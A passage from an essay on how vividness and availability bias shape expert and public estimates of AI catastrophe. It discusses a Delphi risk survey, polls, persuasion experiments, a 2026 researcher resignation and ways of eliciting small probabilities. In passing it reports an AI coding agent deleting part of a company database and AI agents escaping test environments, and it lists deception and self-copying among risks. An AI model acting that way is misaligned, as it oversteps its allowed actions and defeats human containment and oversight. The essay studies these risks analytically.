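| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
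| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | – | about 17% | 9% |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. Even with pragmatic efforts, they gave every risk at least 5%. But $100 billion in damage was enough to count as catastrophic here, whereas the forecasting tournament required about 800 million deaths. One panellist pointed out that putting a million software engineers on $100,000 a year out of work for a year would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was going well. Several others thought that fraud or cybercrime had already passed the financial threshold. So the 21.5% is not an estimate of AI catastrophe in the sense of mass death or a permanent loss of control.

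Combining the figures into a single total would also be a mistake, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but one event could belong to several categories. For example, a race between companies might lead to the release of a model with dangerous capabilities, which someone then uses to build a weapon.

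The order of the top five means little, since their average severities differ by only 0.05. The averages also hide differences in scope. A risk that is certain to cause severe harm scores 4, while one with a 70% chance of negligible harm and a 30% chance of catastrophe scores only 2.2. If severe harm means 100,000 deaths, the second risk has at least three times as many expected deaths despite its lower score. The top level covers everything from a million deaths to the death of everyone, a range of more than 8,000 to one, so even perfect sensitivity to scope among experts would not show up on this scale.

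The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. The paper reports the final ratings but not how far the averages moved between rounds. In written comments, one expert described revising their scores after deciding that many severe harms could be traced to competition between developers, while another kept their view that companies with good environmental management would do only limited harm. The survey pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, which saved time but also made it easy to leave them unchanged.

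Experts who read each other's reasons can pick up vivid images as well as evidence. Before giving their final ratings on misaligned AI, panellists could read a colleague's prediction of "sophisticated, sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure", which the colleague based on trends in the length of tasks AI can complete. The final ratings don't show whether readers responded to the trend or to the image of the attacks.

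### An earlier survey of existential risk scenarios

A survey published in 2021 asked AI safety and governance researchers which kind of existential catastrophe would have occurred if AI had caused one. The researchers divided their probability among a short list of scenarios and an "other" category, and they disagreed considerably about which scenario was most likely.

Their answers can't be compared directly with the Delphi ratings. The shares had to add up to 100%, so a researcher who became more worried about war had to give less to something else. The Delphi experts rated each risk separately and could raise all 24 ratings at once. Someone who thought the total risk was 1% could also give the same shares as someone who thought it was 50%.

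The 2021 definition may have misled some respondents. It covered any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Taken literally, this includes a disaster that happened because people used too *little* AI, such as a plague that better AI would have stopped. One of the organisers later agreed that the instructions should have made this clear. The researchers probably gave too small a share to "other", as people did with the shortened fault trees, though nobody has tested this for AI.

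### Do the rankings favour vivid risks?

The Delphi results count against the simplest version of the bias claim. AI pursuing its own goals is the category closest to the films, but it was not among the five most severe risks. It was also outside the top five when all the experts saw the whole list and chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Power centralisation, which doesn't bring an obvious scene to mind, was in the top five both times. Assuming pragmatic efforts were in place, the experts still gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing catastrophic harm, and environmental harm 12%, the same as weapons and cyberattacks.

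Two features of the study weaken this evidence. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception and self-copying by misaligned AI, so ratings of that category probably reflect some of the fear of a takeover. Because people rated their own fields, the 12% for environmental harm comes from just 34 people who said they had expertise in it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own subjects, and that people who volunteer for a survey of AI risks may be more worried than other experts.

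They also suspect a bias in the direction the theory predicts, writing that the severity thresholds may be easier to envision for security-related harms than for gradual social and economic change. Most people can imagine a virus that kills a million people, but it is much harder to say what a million deaths from inequality would look like, or when to start counting. An expert who can't picture a harm reaching the threshold may assign that outcome too low a probability.

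Experts may have rated gradual risks low because of the five-year limit rather than poor judgment. A weapon could kill a million people in a week, whereas the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could easily take decades. An expert who thought this process was the most likely catastrophe of the century would still be right to rank it low for 2030.

The question about top concerns may be better evidence about recall. If everyone had picked three risks at random, 12.5% of the panel would have chosen each one. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). People who use social media can recall examples of disinformation. Overreliance on AI, another familiar problem, ranked eighth among the concerns but 20th for severity.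 Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have found risks outside their own fields more salient, or that the severity scale may have missed something they cared about.

Some panellists looked beyond likelihood and severity when choosing risks. One picked the loss of human agency because they expected it to be "highly neglected" over the next five years. Another left out risks they thought governments and companies would soon fix, and chose overreliance because it "evolves silently" and would be hard to reverse. These are good reasons for concern, and they work against any tendency to choose vivid events.

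The way the list groups risks also affects which category ranks first. Autonomous weapons, bioweapons and cyberattacks share one category, while the gradual loss of human influence is spread over at least five: loss of agency, power centralisation, inequality and unemployment, the devaluation of human effort, and governance failure. Suppose 40% of the panel had used one of their three choices on gradual loss, split evenly among the five categories. Each category would have received 8%, less than it would get by chance, and weapons would have come first with 26.8%. Splitting weapons into three categories and merging the other five could reverse the result even if no one's views changed.

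Experts rated each risk separately, so the list can't fully capture an accumulative catastrophe, however it is arranged. Kasirzadeh argues that harms that are survivable individually can be fatal in combination.

### Incidents as examples and as evidence

Experts on the panel often supported their ratings with incidents they remembered. One recalled a social media story about an AI coding agent that had deleted part of a company's database, and imagined the same happening to American air passenger records. This is a sensible use of an example, since the same kind of error could do more damage elsewhere. Another expert cited the Boeing crashes as deaths caused by AI that nobody could explain. But the flight-control software involved in the 737 MAX crashes followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, so the crashes had little to do with the risk the expert was rating.

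The panel finished before the publicised incidents of 2026 in which AI agents got out of their test environments. Incidents like these are easy to recall, and they are also real evidence. How much they should change an estimate depends on how surprising they would be if AI were easy to contain. Take someone who gives a 10% chance to the view that advanced AI is very hard to contain. They think an escape within the year is 90% likely if that view is right and 30% likely if it is wrong. After one escape, their confidence in the view should rise to:

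(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

That is a large change, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it as availability bias. But a second article about the same escape should not change the person's estimate, and an escape that testers had made easy by removing the usual safeguards should change it much less. If the estimate keeps rising with each new headline, the person is responding to the coverage. The escape is also mainly evidence about whether people can contain AI, and much weaker evidence about whether an escaped system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

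Even experts who weigh every incident correctly could end up with a lopsided view of AI risk. A system breaking out of a test is a news story with a date and a culprit, but there is usually nothing to report when a ministry starts approving AI advice without reading it. Evidence of gradual loss would come from slow-moving statistics, such as the share of income that goes to workers or the share of official decisions that a person examines. People who follow AI risk through incidents will therefore hear far more about sudden dangers than gradual ones, much as newspaper readers in 1978 heard about homicide and not diabetes.

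### Separating vividness from probability

An experiment could vary how vividly a catastrophe is described without changing the evidence for it. Researchers would describe a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of influence, each once as a story with characters, dates and scenes and once as a plain summary. The two versions of each catastrophe would make the same claims, describe the same steps and cite the same sources. Each AI expert would read one randomly assigned account, answer a short test of what it said, and rate how easily they could picture the outcome. They would then estimate the probability of each kind of catastrophe by 2100 and say which deserved more attention.

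If vividness raises estimates, people who read a story should give its outcome a higher probability than people who read the matching summary. The effect should be larger for the gradual catastrophe, since most experts can already picture a takeover. If the stories change which danger experts want to work on but not their probability estimates, vividness is affecting what they attend to without distorting their forecasts. The comprehension test matters because people may remember more of a story than of a summary, which would give them more evidence as well as a clearer picture.

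Field's comparison of a dramatic account with a magazine article was a partial version of this, but it was too small, and it could not isolate the effect of vividness because the two texts made different claims. Researchers would need about 175 experts per text to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between a story and its summary. Four texts would require 700 experts, more than two and a half times as many as joined the Delphi panel.

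## Vivid scenarios in public opinion and public deliberation

Most people will never work through a list of 24 AI risks. They hear about AI catastrophe from news stories, films and each other, so a person can hear the same scenario many times from people who all got it from one source. By Tversky and Kahneman's account, this repetition could make the scenario seem more likely even if the person has learned nothing new.

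### How claims about a risk feed on one another

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this process an availability cascade in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). A striking event gets people talking about a danger, which makes it easier to recall and so more believable, and those who are persuaded add to the talk. Some join in because they know little about the risk and sensibly treat other people's beliefs as evidence. Others want approval, so they repeat what they think everyone believes and hide their doubts.

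Suppose the residents of a town decide, one after another, whether a factory is dangerous. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and each hears what the earlier residents concluded. If the first two conclude that the factory is dangerous, a third whose own evidence suggests it is safe should still agree with them, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one, and so should everyone after that. The whole town then agrees based on two people's evidence, and if the factory is safe, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that both of those people were misled. Their evidence should make an undecided person 84% sure that the factory is dangerous, but someone who hears ten neighbours agree and mistakes them for ten independent judges will be more than 99.9% sure.

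One of Kuran and Sunstein's main cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where buried chemical waste caused a national scare in the late 1970s. They imagine a resident who thinks the press is overreacting. At first she finds neighbours and newspaper columns that agree with her. As fewer doubters speak up, she wonders whether she has missed something obvious. Eventually she joins in the alarm, which leaves the remaining doubters even more isolated.

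Kuran and Sunstein call people who try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". The term covers both a campaigner who publicises the risk of extinction from AI and a company that publicises AI's medical breakthroughs. Kuran and Sunstein think most availability entrepreneurs believe their own claims, partly because their friends do. They chose their main cases because they thought the public had overreacted, so the cases show that cascades can mislead people but not how often they do.

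### Risks that get no hearing

The same process can silence people who are right. If anyone who talks about a serious danger gets treated as a fanatic, those who privately agree will keep quiet, and each will think they are alone. Kuran and Sunstein give global warming as a possible example, and say that a campaign can do good in such cases by breaking the silence.

Some critics want less public discussion of AI extinction. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and deal with present risks, a demand that *Big bang, low bar* disputes. A researcher interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a more careful point: thought experiments about superintelligence are easy to talk about because they are so vivid, but that doesn't make superintelligence the greatest risk. This is a good reason not to rank risks by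 how much people discuss them, but not a reason to ignore hypothetical risks, since every unprecedented catastrophe is hypothetical until it happens.

People seem to worry more about familiar dangers. In one YouGov poll, 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 44% thought the same of AI. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI was more likely than nuclear weapons to do this. Availability could explain the public's ranking, because almost everyone has seen pictures of a nuclear explosion, but people may also have good reasons to fear weapons that already exist.

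In *Precautions against What?*, Sunstein (2005) argues that nobody can take precautions against everything, because precautions create risks of their own. For example, slowing AI down might delay a cure for a disease. People who say they are being cautious are therefore often guarding against whichever danger comes to mind most easily.

### Headlines and reading packets

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' worry in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation) or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines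 in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
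| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After a correction for the number of tests, only the two results for existential harm and the +0.18 for immediate harm were statistically significant. The −0.42, the only result that looks like distraction, narrowly missed significance and didn't recur in the larger June experiment. In all conditions of that experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

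Reading five headlines can make AI seem slightly more dangerous. The average would rise by 0.25 if a quarter of readers moved up one point and the rest didn't change their answers. The "capability" question also asked how likely AI was to cause a harm *or* be capable of causing it, and Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that this mixes different judgments. Their main text does not report the effect on the judged likelihood of existential harm within ten years, which is the measure closest to a forecast.

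The experiments are better evidence about distraction, but they don't settle the question. People can rate every danger higher at once, but a parliament has limited time, so coverage of extinction could push a law on biased hiring software off its agenda even if every voter remained just as worried about bias.

Headlines about extinction carry information as well as vivid images, so these results can't separate the effects of the two. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) came closer by varying the wording of a text while keeping its content the same. The 718 American participants read several pages about chatbots or recommendation systems. One version said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The human-sounding language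 made little or no difference to people's views on AI, including whether humans might lose control of it. This suggests that readers respond more to what a text claims than to how lively its wording is, though describing a program as thinking is much milder than describing it killing everyone.

Another 97 people read a packet about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and trusted safety testing less, but the results on loss of control were inconclusive. This packet had no comparison group. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, so part of that change may come from the questions. The result on AI's effect on society is more reliable because they worded that question the same way both times.

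Extinction may not be vivid to most people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when messages are about nearby harms, such as losing a job or damage to mental health. They work for campaign and policy groups and wanted to know which messages mobilise people, not which ones give people accurate beliefs.

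Drama can also put readers off. In Field's survey of AI experts, readers found a summary of the dangers by the AI researcher Stuart Russell more convincing than any other text, including the dramatic account of the near future. One respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". None of these experiments used a film, so they did not test Yudkowsky's suspicion about the *Terminator*.

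### The Harvard event

A live talk is a stronger treatment than five headlines. In March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

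Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the answers of the 89 people who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event. Respondents chose one of seven probability ranges in answer to a slightly adapted version of the AI Impacts question about human extinction or disempowerment. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which exaggerates the change, since 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. Another 29 gave a higher answer and six gave a lower one. Using the middle of each range, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

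| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had never heard the arguments. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%. People also became slightly more confident in their estimates, especially those new to the subject.

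This audience was atypical. In 2024, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates had agreed with the same statement about priorities, and the AI researchers' median answer to the AI Impacts question was 5%. People who attend a talk based on a book with that title may also be unusually open to its argument. And 40 people answered only the first survey, so anyone who left early because they disliked the talk is missing from the results.

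The wording pushed estimates up too. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Someone who gives a 70% chance of disaster on that assumption, but sees a 50% chance that governments will step in and cut the risk to 10%, puts the overall risk at 40%. The audience's 70% therefore applies only if companies do proceed largely unimpeded.

Anonymity reduces social pressure but doesn't remove it. After an hour with a speaker who plainly wants a particular answer, some people will give it out of politeness, or because they want to have learned something. No second audience heard a different talk, so the survey can't show how much of the change came from Soares's arguments. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the study.

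### Learning or persuasion?

Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but a gripping one-sided story would also make people more confident. The larger shifts among newcomers are similarly ambiguous, because newcomers had the most to learn and were also the least able to spot a weak argument. If vividness alone had caused the shifts, the experts should have moved upwards too, since they heard the same talk. None did, but there were only ten of them, and they may already have been familiar with the images.

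Probability theory offers a better test of whether a talk informs its audience. People who weigh evidence properly can't expect, on average, to change their minds in a particular direction, because if they did, they would already have changed them. Suppose someone at 50% thinks there is an 80% chance that a talk will raise their estimate to 60%. To be consistent, they must expect it to fall to 10% otherwise, since 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. A single audience can still move up after a talk, because the arguments may be better than people expected. But if audiences for Soares always move up, and audiences for an equally skilled sceptic always move down, the speakers are persuading people more than informing them. The Harvard audience did not hear a sceptic, so we can't make that comparison for it.

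Public deliberation aims to solve this problem. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of the public, then give participants briefing papers that people with opposing views have checked. Participants discuss the issue in small groups and question experts from several sides before taking the survey again. Random selection helps avoid an unrepresentative audience like the one Soares had, and a comparison group that doesn't deliberate can show how opinions would have changed anyway.

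Public forums on AI have mostly discussed topics other than catastrophe. In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. In 2024 the Belgian government asked a panel of 60 randomly chosen citizens for their vision of AI in the European Union. Neither forum set out to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so a shift of opinion in either would be weak evidence of how people judge extinction.

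The agenda matters as much as the balance of the briefing. If the briefing papers cover how polite chatbots are and leave out extinction, participants may assume that experts aren't worried about it, much as students who saw a shortened fault tree forgot about the battery. If half the papers are about extinction, participants may conclude that experts talk about little else. AI companies have an interest in the first agenda, and groups that campaign against AI have an interest in the second. Organisers could randomly give some groups an extra chapter on extinction and compare their priorities with those of the other groups.

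The 2023 debate suggests that longer discussion may also change people's views less than a single evening does. But its participants already had firm views, whereas a random sample of the public would mostly be people like the newcomers at Harvard.

### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) reports that he had worked on training AI models there and at OpenAI, and that he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His post had 104 million views by the next day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

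This looks like the start of an availability cascade. The event was striking and centred on a named person, and a senior colleague's agreement made it easier for others to voice the same fear. Polls then became news themselves. Ten days after the resignation, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a Politico poll. Readers who saw that headline learned a good deal about what other people believed but nothing about AI itself.

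The news also contained some evidence. Coxon gave up a job at a leading company, which suggests he meant what he wrote. But AI companies employ so many people that one might well resign in alarm even if the risk were small. People learned little from Hubinger's estimate if they already knew that many AI researchers give figures of 5% or 10%. Those who had assumed that the companies' own staff saw no danger had more reason to change their minds.

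Polls before and after the resignation don't show how much it changed opinion, because pollsters asked different questions. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and repeated the question that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports an almost identical question from late 2024. A Yahoo News and YouGov poll from October 2025, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), asked how *likely* AI was to destroy humanity. Two polls came after the resignation, one reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and the other in Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

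| Date | What Americans said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| November 2023 | The same | 43% |
| Late 2024 | The same | 36% |
| October 2025 | Very or somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| Mid-September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Late September 2026 | Concerned about a possible threat to human survival | 73% |

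The 20-point difference between 53% and 73% is not a reliable measure of Coxon's effect, because a person can be concerned about a threat they think unlikely, and a "possible threat to human survival" is a weaker phrase than "destroy humanity". The rise from 36% to 53% came before he resigned, and it may also be partly due to wording. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, supports the view that worry was growing, but it can't separate the effect of the resignation from that of other news, including the AI agents that had got out of their test environments.

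YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. Ease of recall alone should have made conservatives more worried too, unless they had heard much less about the danger. Kuran and Sunstein's "local" cascades, in which a belief spreads within one group because its members listen to each other, fit this pattern better. The split may be recent, since Clearer Thinking found no significant link between politics and overall concern about AI in October 2025, though its measure combined many worries.

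Even when alarm was highest, talk of extinction didn't displace other concerns. Quinnipiac found that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity, and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Worry also didn't stop people from using AI. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half the British public still used it every week.

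In spring 2023, a statement by leading AI scientists and executives compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and YouGov (2023) recorded a ten-point jump in the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival. In the United States, concern then fell from 46% to 36% by the end of 2024, while AI models became far more capable. Two uneventful years may have reassured some people, but fading coverage would also have lowered concern. Another drop in 2027 without any good news about AI safety would suggest that many people had been responding to the headlines. ORI's *The End of the World*, a research project funded until April 2028, plans national surveys and message experiments on extinction that could help test this explanation.

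## Question formats, consistency checks and scoring rules that may correct the biases

Warning people about a bias rarely removes it. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, reviewed earlier attempts to improve judgment and found that telling people about common errors was the cheapest method and the least effective. The students who estimated causes of death, for example, did hardly any better after a warning that publicity and imaginability could mislead them. Other remedies change how the question is asked.

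A question about the value of preventing losses can draw people's attention to a number they would otherwise overlook, as unit asking does. Karger and colleagues, in their 2022 plan for forecasting tournaments on existential risk, suggest asking how much a policy would lower the probability of disaster in absolute terms. Halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 sounds much like halving a risk of 1 in 100,000, but if the disaster is extinction, the first saves an expected 4.1 million lives and the second 41,000. Nobody seems to have tested whether this wording changes people's priorities on AI. It might, since people preferred to send the water-purification plane to small camps when they read what proportion of the need it would meet.

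### Giving small probabilities more room

On a ten-centimetre line that runs from 0% to 100%, 1% is one millimetre from the end and 0.01% is a hundredth of a millimetre. Anyone who marks an answer by eye will put the two in the same place. A logarithmic scale gives the same space to every factor of ten, so 1 in 10,000 is as far from 1 in 100,000 as 1 in 10 is from 1 in 100. This helps people who give every small probability the same answer because a linear scale has no room to separate them.

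There is good evidence that coarse scales lose information. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that rounding superforecasters' predictions to the nearest ten percentage points made them less accurate. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who worked on this research, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped most with very rare events, such as mass atrocities. But the forecasters in this research were practised, and their questions soon resolved. An AI expert may not be able to tell a 0.01% risk from a 0.001% risk, even on a scale fine enough to record the difference.

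The scale can also influence the answers. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) describes two Dutch cancer specialists who had to mark several probabilities on one line and seemed to space their marks to look neat. On a logarithmic line from 1 in a million to certainty, the midpoint is 1 in 1,000, so a person with no idea who marks the middle will say 0.1%. The same person would say 50% on an ordinary line. Words added to the scale can be misread. The researchers meant "improbable" to stand for about 15%, but the specialists took it to mean 5% or less, because oncologists use the word with patients for things that are almost impossible.

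Reference events, whose probabilities are known, give people something to compare their answers with. In a trial on AI risk, members of the public gave estimates of the chance of extinction that fell by a factor of hundreds of thousands when researchers showed them ten known probabilities and also asked for answers as "1 in X" instead of percentages. If the examples caused even part of that fall, the choice of examples matters a great deal.

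Deaths from disasters are poor comparisons for the chance of extinction. Mellers and colleagues put an American's yearly risk of death at 1 in 3.5 million from terrorism, 1 in 8 million from floods and 1 in 9 million from earthquakes. A list of these would pull every answer towards one in several million. Anyone who compares these yearly figures with the chance of extinction by 2100 will also be out by a factor of about 75, because a risk of 1 in 3.5 million a year adds up to about 1 in 47,000 over seventy-five years.

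Runs of heads in coin tosses would work better. The chance of three heads in a row is 1 in 8, seven is 1 in 128, ten is 1 in 1,024 and twenty is about 1 in a million. Organisers can space these examples evenly along the whole scale, and respondents won't associate them with frightening news reports. The length of the list could still anchor answers, because a list that goes down to 1 in a million suggests that such answers are normal. To test this, organisers could give half the respondents a list that stops at ten heads and the other half one that goes on to twenty-five.

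Karger and colleagues also propose giving forecasters a probability and asking them for the number of deaths. For example, a forecaster might answer that AI has a 1% chance of killing more than 50 million people by 2100, and a 0.1% chance of killing more than 2 billion. Forecasters can't ignore the size of the loss in this format, because it is the answer they have to give. No survey of AI catastrophe seems to have used this method.

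### More likely or less likely

People may be better at comparing risks than at putting a number on one. The graduates whose estimates changed so much with the format attributed about half of the total extinction risk to AI in both formats. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) announced the Forecasting Research Institute's plans to name a known risk, such as being struck by lightning, and ask whether the risk in question is higher or lower. Someone who thinks AI extinction is less likely than seven heads in a row but more likely than ten has put it between 0.1% and 0.8% without writing down a number. In a comment on the announcement, Stan Pinsent suggested having people first choose a range, such as "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000", and then narrow it.

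The first comparison may become an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman produced this effect with a wheel of fortune by asking people whether the true percentage was above or below the number on the wheel before they gave their own estimate. Organisers can check for anchoring by starting half the respondents with a coin toss and half with lightning. If the first group settles near 1% and the second near 0.001%, the starting point has largely determined the answers. If both settle near 0.1%, there is more reason to trust that figure.

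It is also better to compare AI catastrophe with a risk that is also hard to picture. Nuclear war is much easier to picture, so ranking AI catastrophe against it would bring back the bias that the comparison was supposed to avoid.

### Measuring the effect that remains

No format is neutral, so researchers should also randomise the format and report how much it changes the answers. This stops readers from mistaking an effect of the question for an opinion about AI, though it doesn't correct anyone's answer. AI Impacts randomised the wording of its questions to AI researchers, but always asked for percentages.

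Researchers could test question formats with a small number of experts. Suppose experts' answers typically differ from the group's average by a factor of about 30, or 1.5 powers of ten. With 35 experts answering each of two versions of a question, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a tenfold difference between the average answers. Detecting a twofold difference would take about 390 experts per version, but a difference that small matters much less when experts disagree by a factor of a hundred.

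If the two versions gave different answers, averaging them would hide the problem. If one group said 3% and the other 0.03%, the ordinary average would be about 1.5%, which is half the higher answer and barely reflects the lower one. The geometric mean would be 0.3%, which is a factor of ten from each answer but may be just as wrong. It would be more useful to publish both figures and ask whether any decision depends on which is right. The decision to adopt a safety measure does not, for example, if the measure is worth its cost even at 0.03%.

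### Checking a grid of answers

A consistency check can test for insensitivity to both time and severity. The organiser asks for the probability of several levels of disaster by several dates, then looks for answers that contradict each other. The grid below shows a hypothetical expert's answers for deaths caused by AI.

| AI kills | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity | 0.5% | 4% | 10% |
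| At least half of humanity | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |
| Everyone | 0.05% | **3%** | 4% |

The figures should never fall from left to right or rise from top to bottom. The 3% in bold is higher than the 2% above it, which breaks the second rule. A good follow-up question is "You gave 3% to AI killing everyone by 2050, but 2% to AI killing at least half of humanity. Which would you change, and why?"

The organiser shouldn't suggest which figure is wrong. The expert may have pictured a takeover in detail when answering about extinction but thought only vaguely about the death of half of humanity, in which case they might lower the 3%. Or they might realise they forgot takeovers when answering the question about half of humanity, and raise the 2%. Both corrections remove the contradiction, but they move the overall estimate of risk in opposite directions.

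Answers can be worth questioning even when they break no rule. This expert gives a 6% chance that at least half of humanity dies by 2100 and a 4% chance that everyone does, which implies that a disaster that kills at least half of humanity has a two-in-three chance of killing everyone. Pinsent suggested showing people ratios like this and letting them change their answers. Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, proposed adding more levels between the death of a tenth of humanity and extinction. The 2022 tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors, and Grilo suspected that many forecasters were picturing a loss of 99% to 99.99%, though even a 99.99% loss would leave about 820,000 people alive.

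The check works only if any disaster that counts at one level of severity also counts at every lower level. The 2022 tournament's five-year limit applied to catastrophe but not to extinction. Someone who expected AI to cause a slow decline over a century could therefore have given extinction the higher probability without contradicting themselves.

Another check is to add up the probabilities of separate causes. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes answering a series of online questions about extinction from different causes. He noticed that his probabilities were going to add up to more than 100%, so he lowered them all. He thought that if he had considered only a few causes, he would have been too confident in them. This is one person's experience, but the check did change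 his estimates of existential risk. Karger and colleagues recommend similar checks, such as comparing the probability of a war in the next three years with the probabilities for each year separately.

A coherent set of answers can still be completely wrong. If the expert changed the 3% to 1% and then divided every figure in the grid by a hundred, the new grid would pass every test, and so would one with every figure doubled. An expert can also guess one cell and calculate the rest with a simple rule, such as halving the figure for each step in severity, which would produce a grid that looks thoughtful but contains only one judgment.

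Showing people all nine questions together is likely to improve their answers, because they will notice that dates and severity matter. But it also hides how much they would have neglected dates and severity if they had seen only one question, as most readers of a news story or policy report will. To measure the bias, researchers need to give different questions to different people, as the Good Judgment Project did with its question about Assad.

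### Scoring rules for rare events

Forecasters may think harder if they know someone will score their answers. A scoring rule assigns a forecast a penalty based on the outcome, and it is "proper" if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. The two best-known proper rules treat rare events very differently.

The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 0.01%. Compared with someone who gives the correct 1%, the forecaster's expected extra Brier penalty is:

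(0.01 − 0.0001)^2 ≈ 0.0001

The expected extra logarithmic penalty is:

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.9999) ≈ 0.036

If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 0.01% has an expected Brier penalty about 0.0001 higher than one who says 1%. Saying that a fair coin has a 51% chance of landing on heads, instead of 50%, raises the expected penalty by the same amount. Under the logarithmic score, the expected extra penalty for the disaster forecast is about 180 times as large as for the coin forecast.

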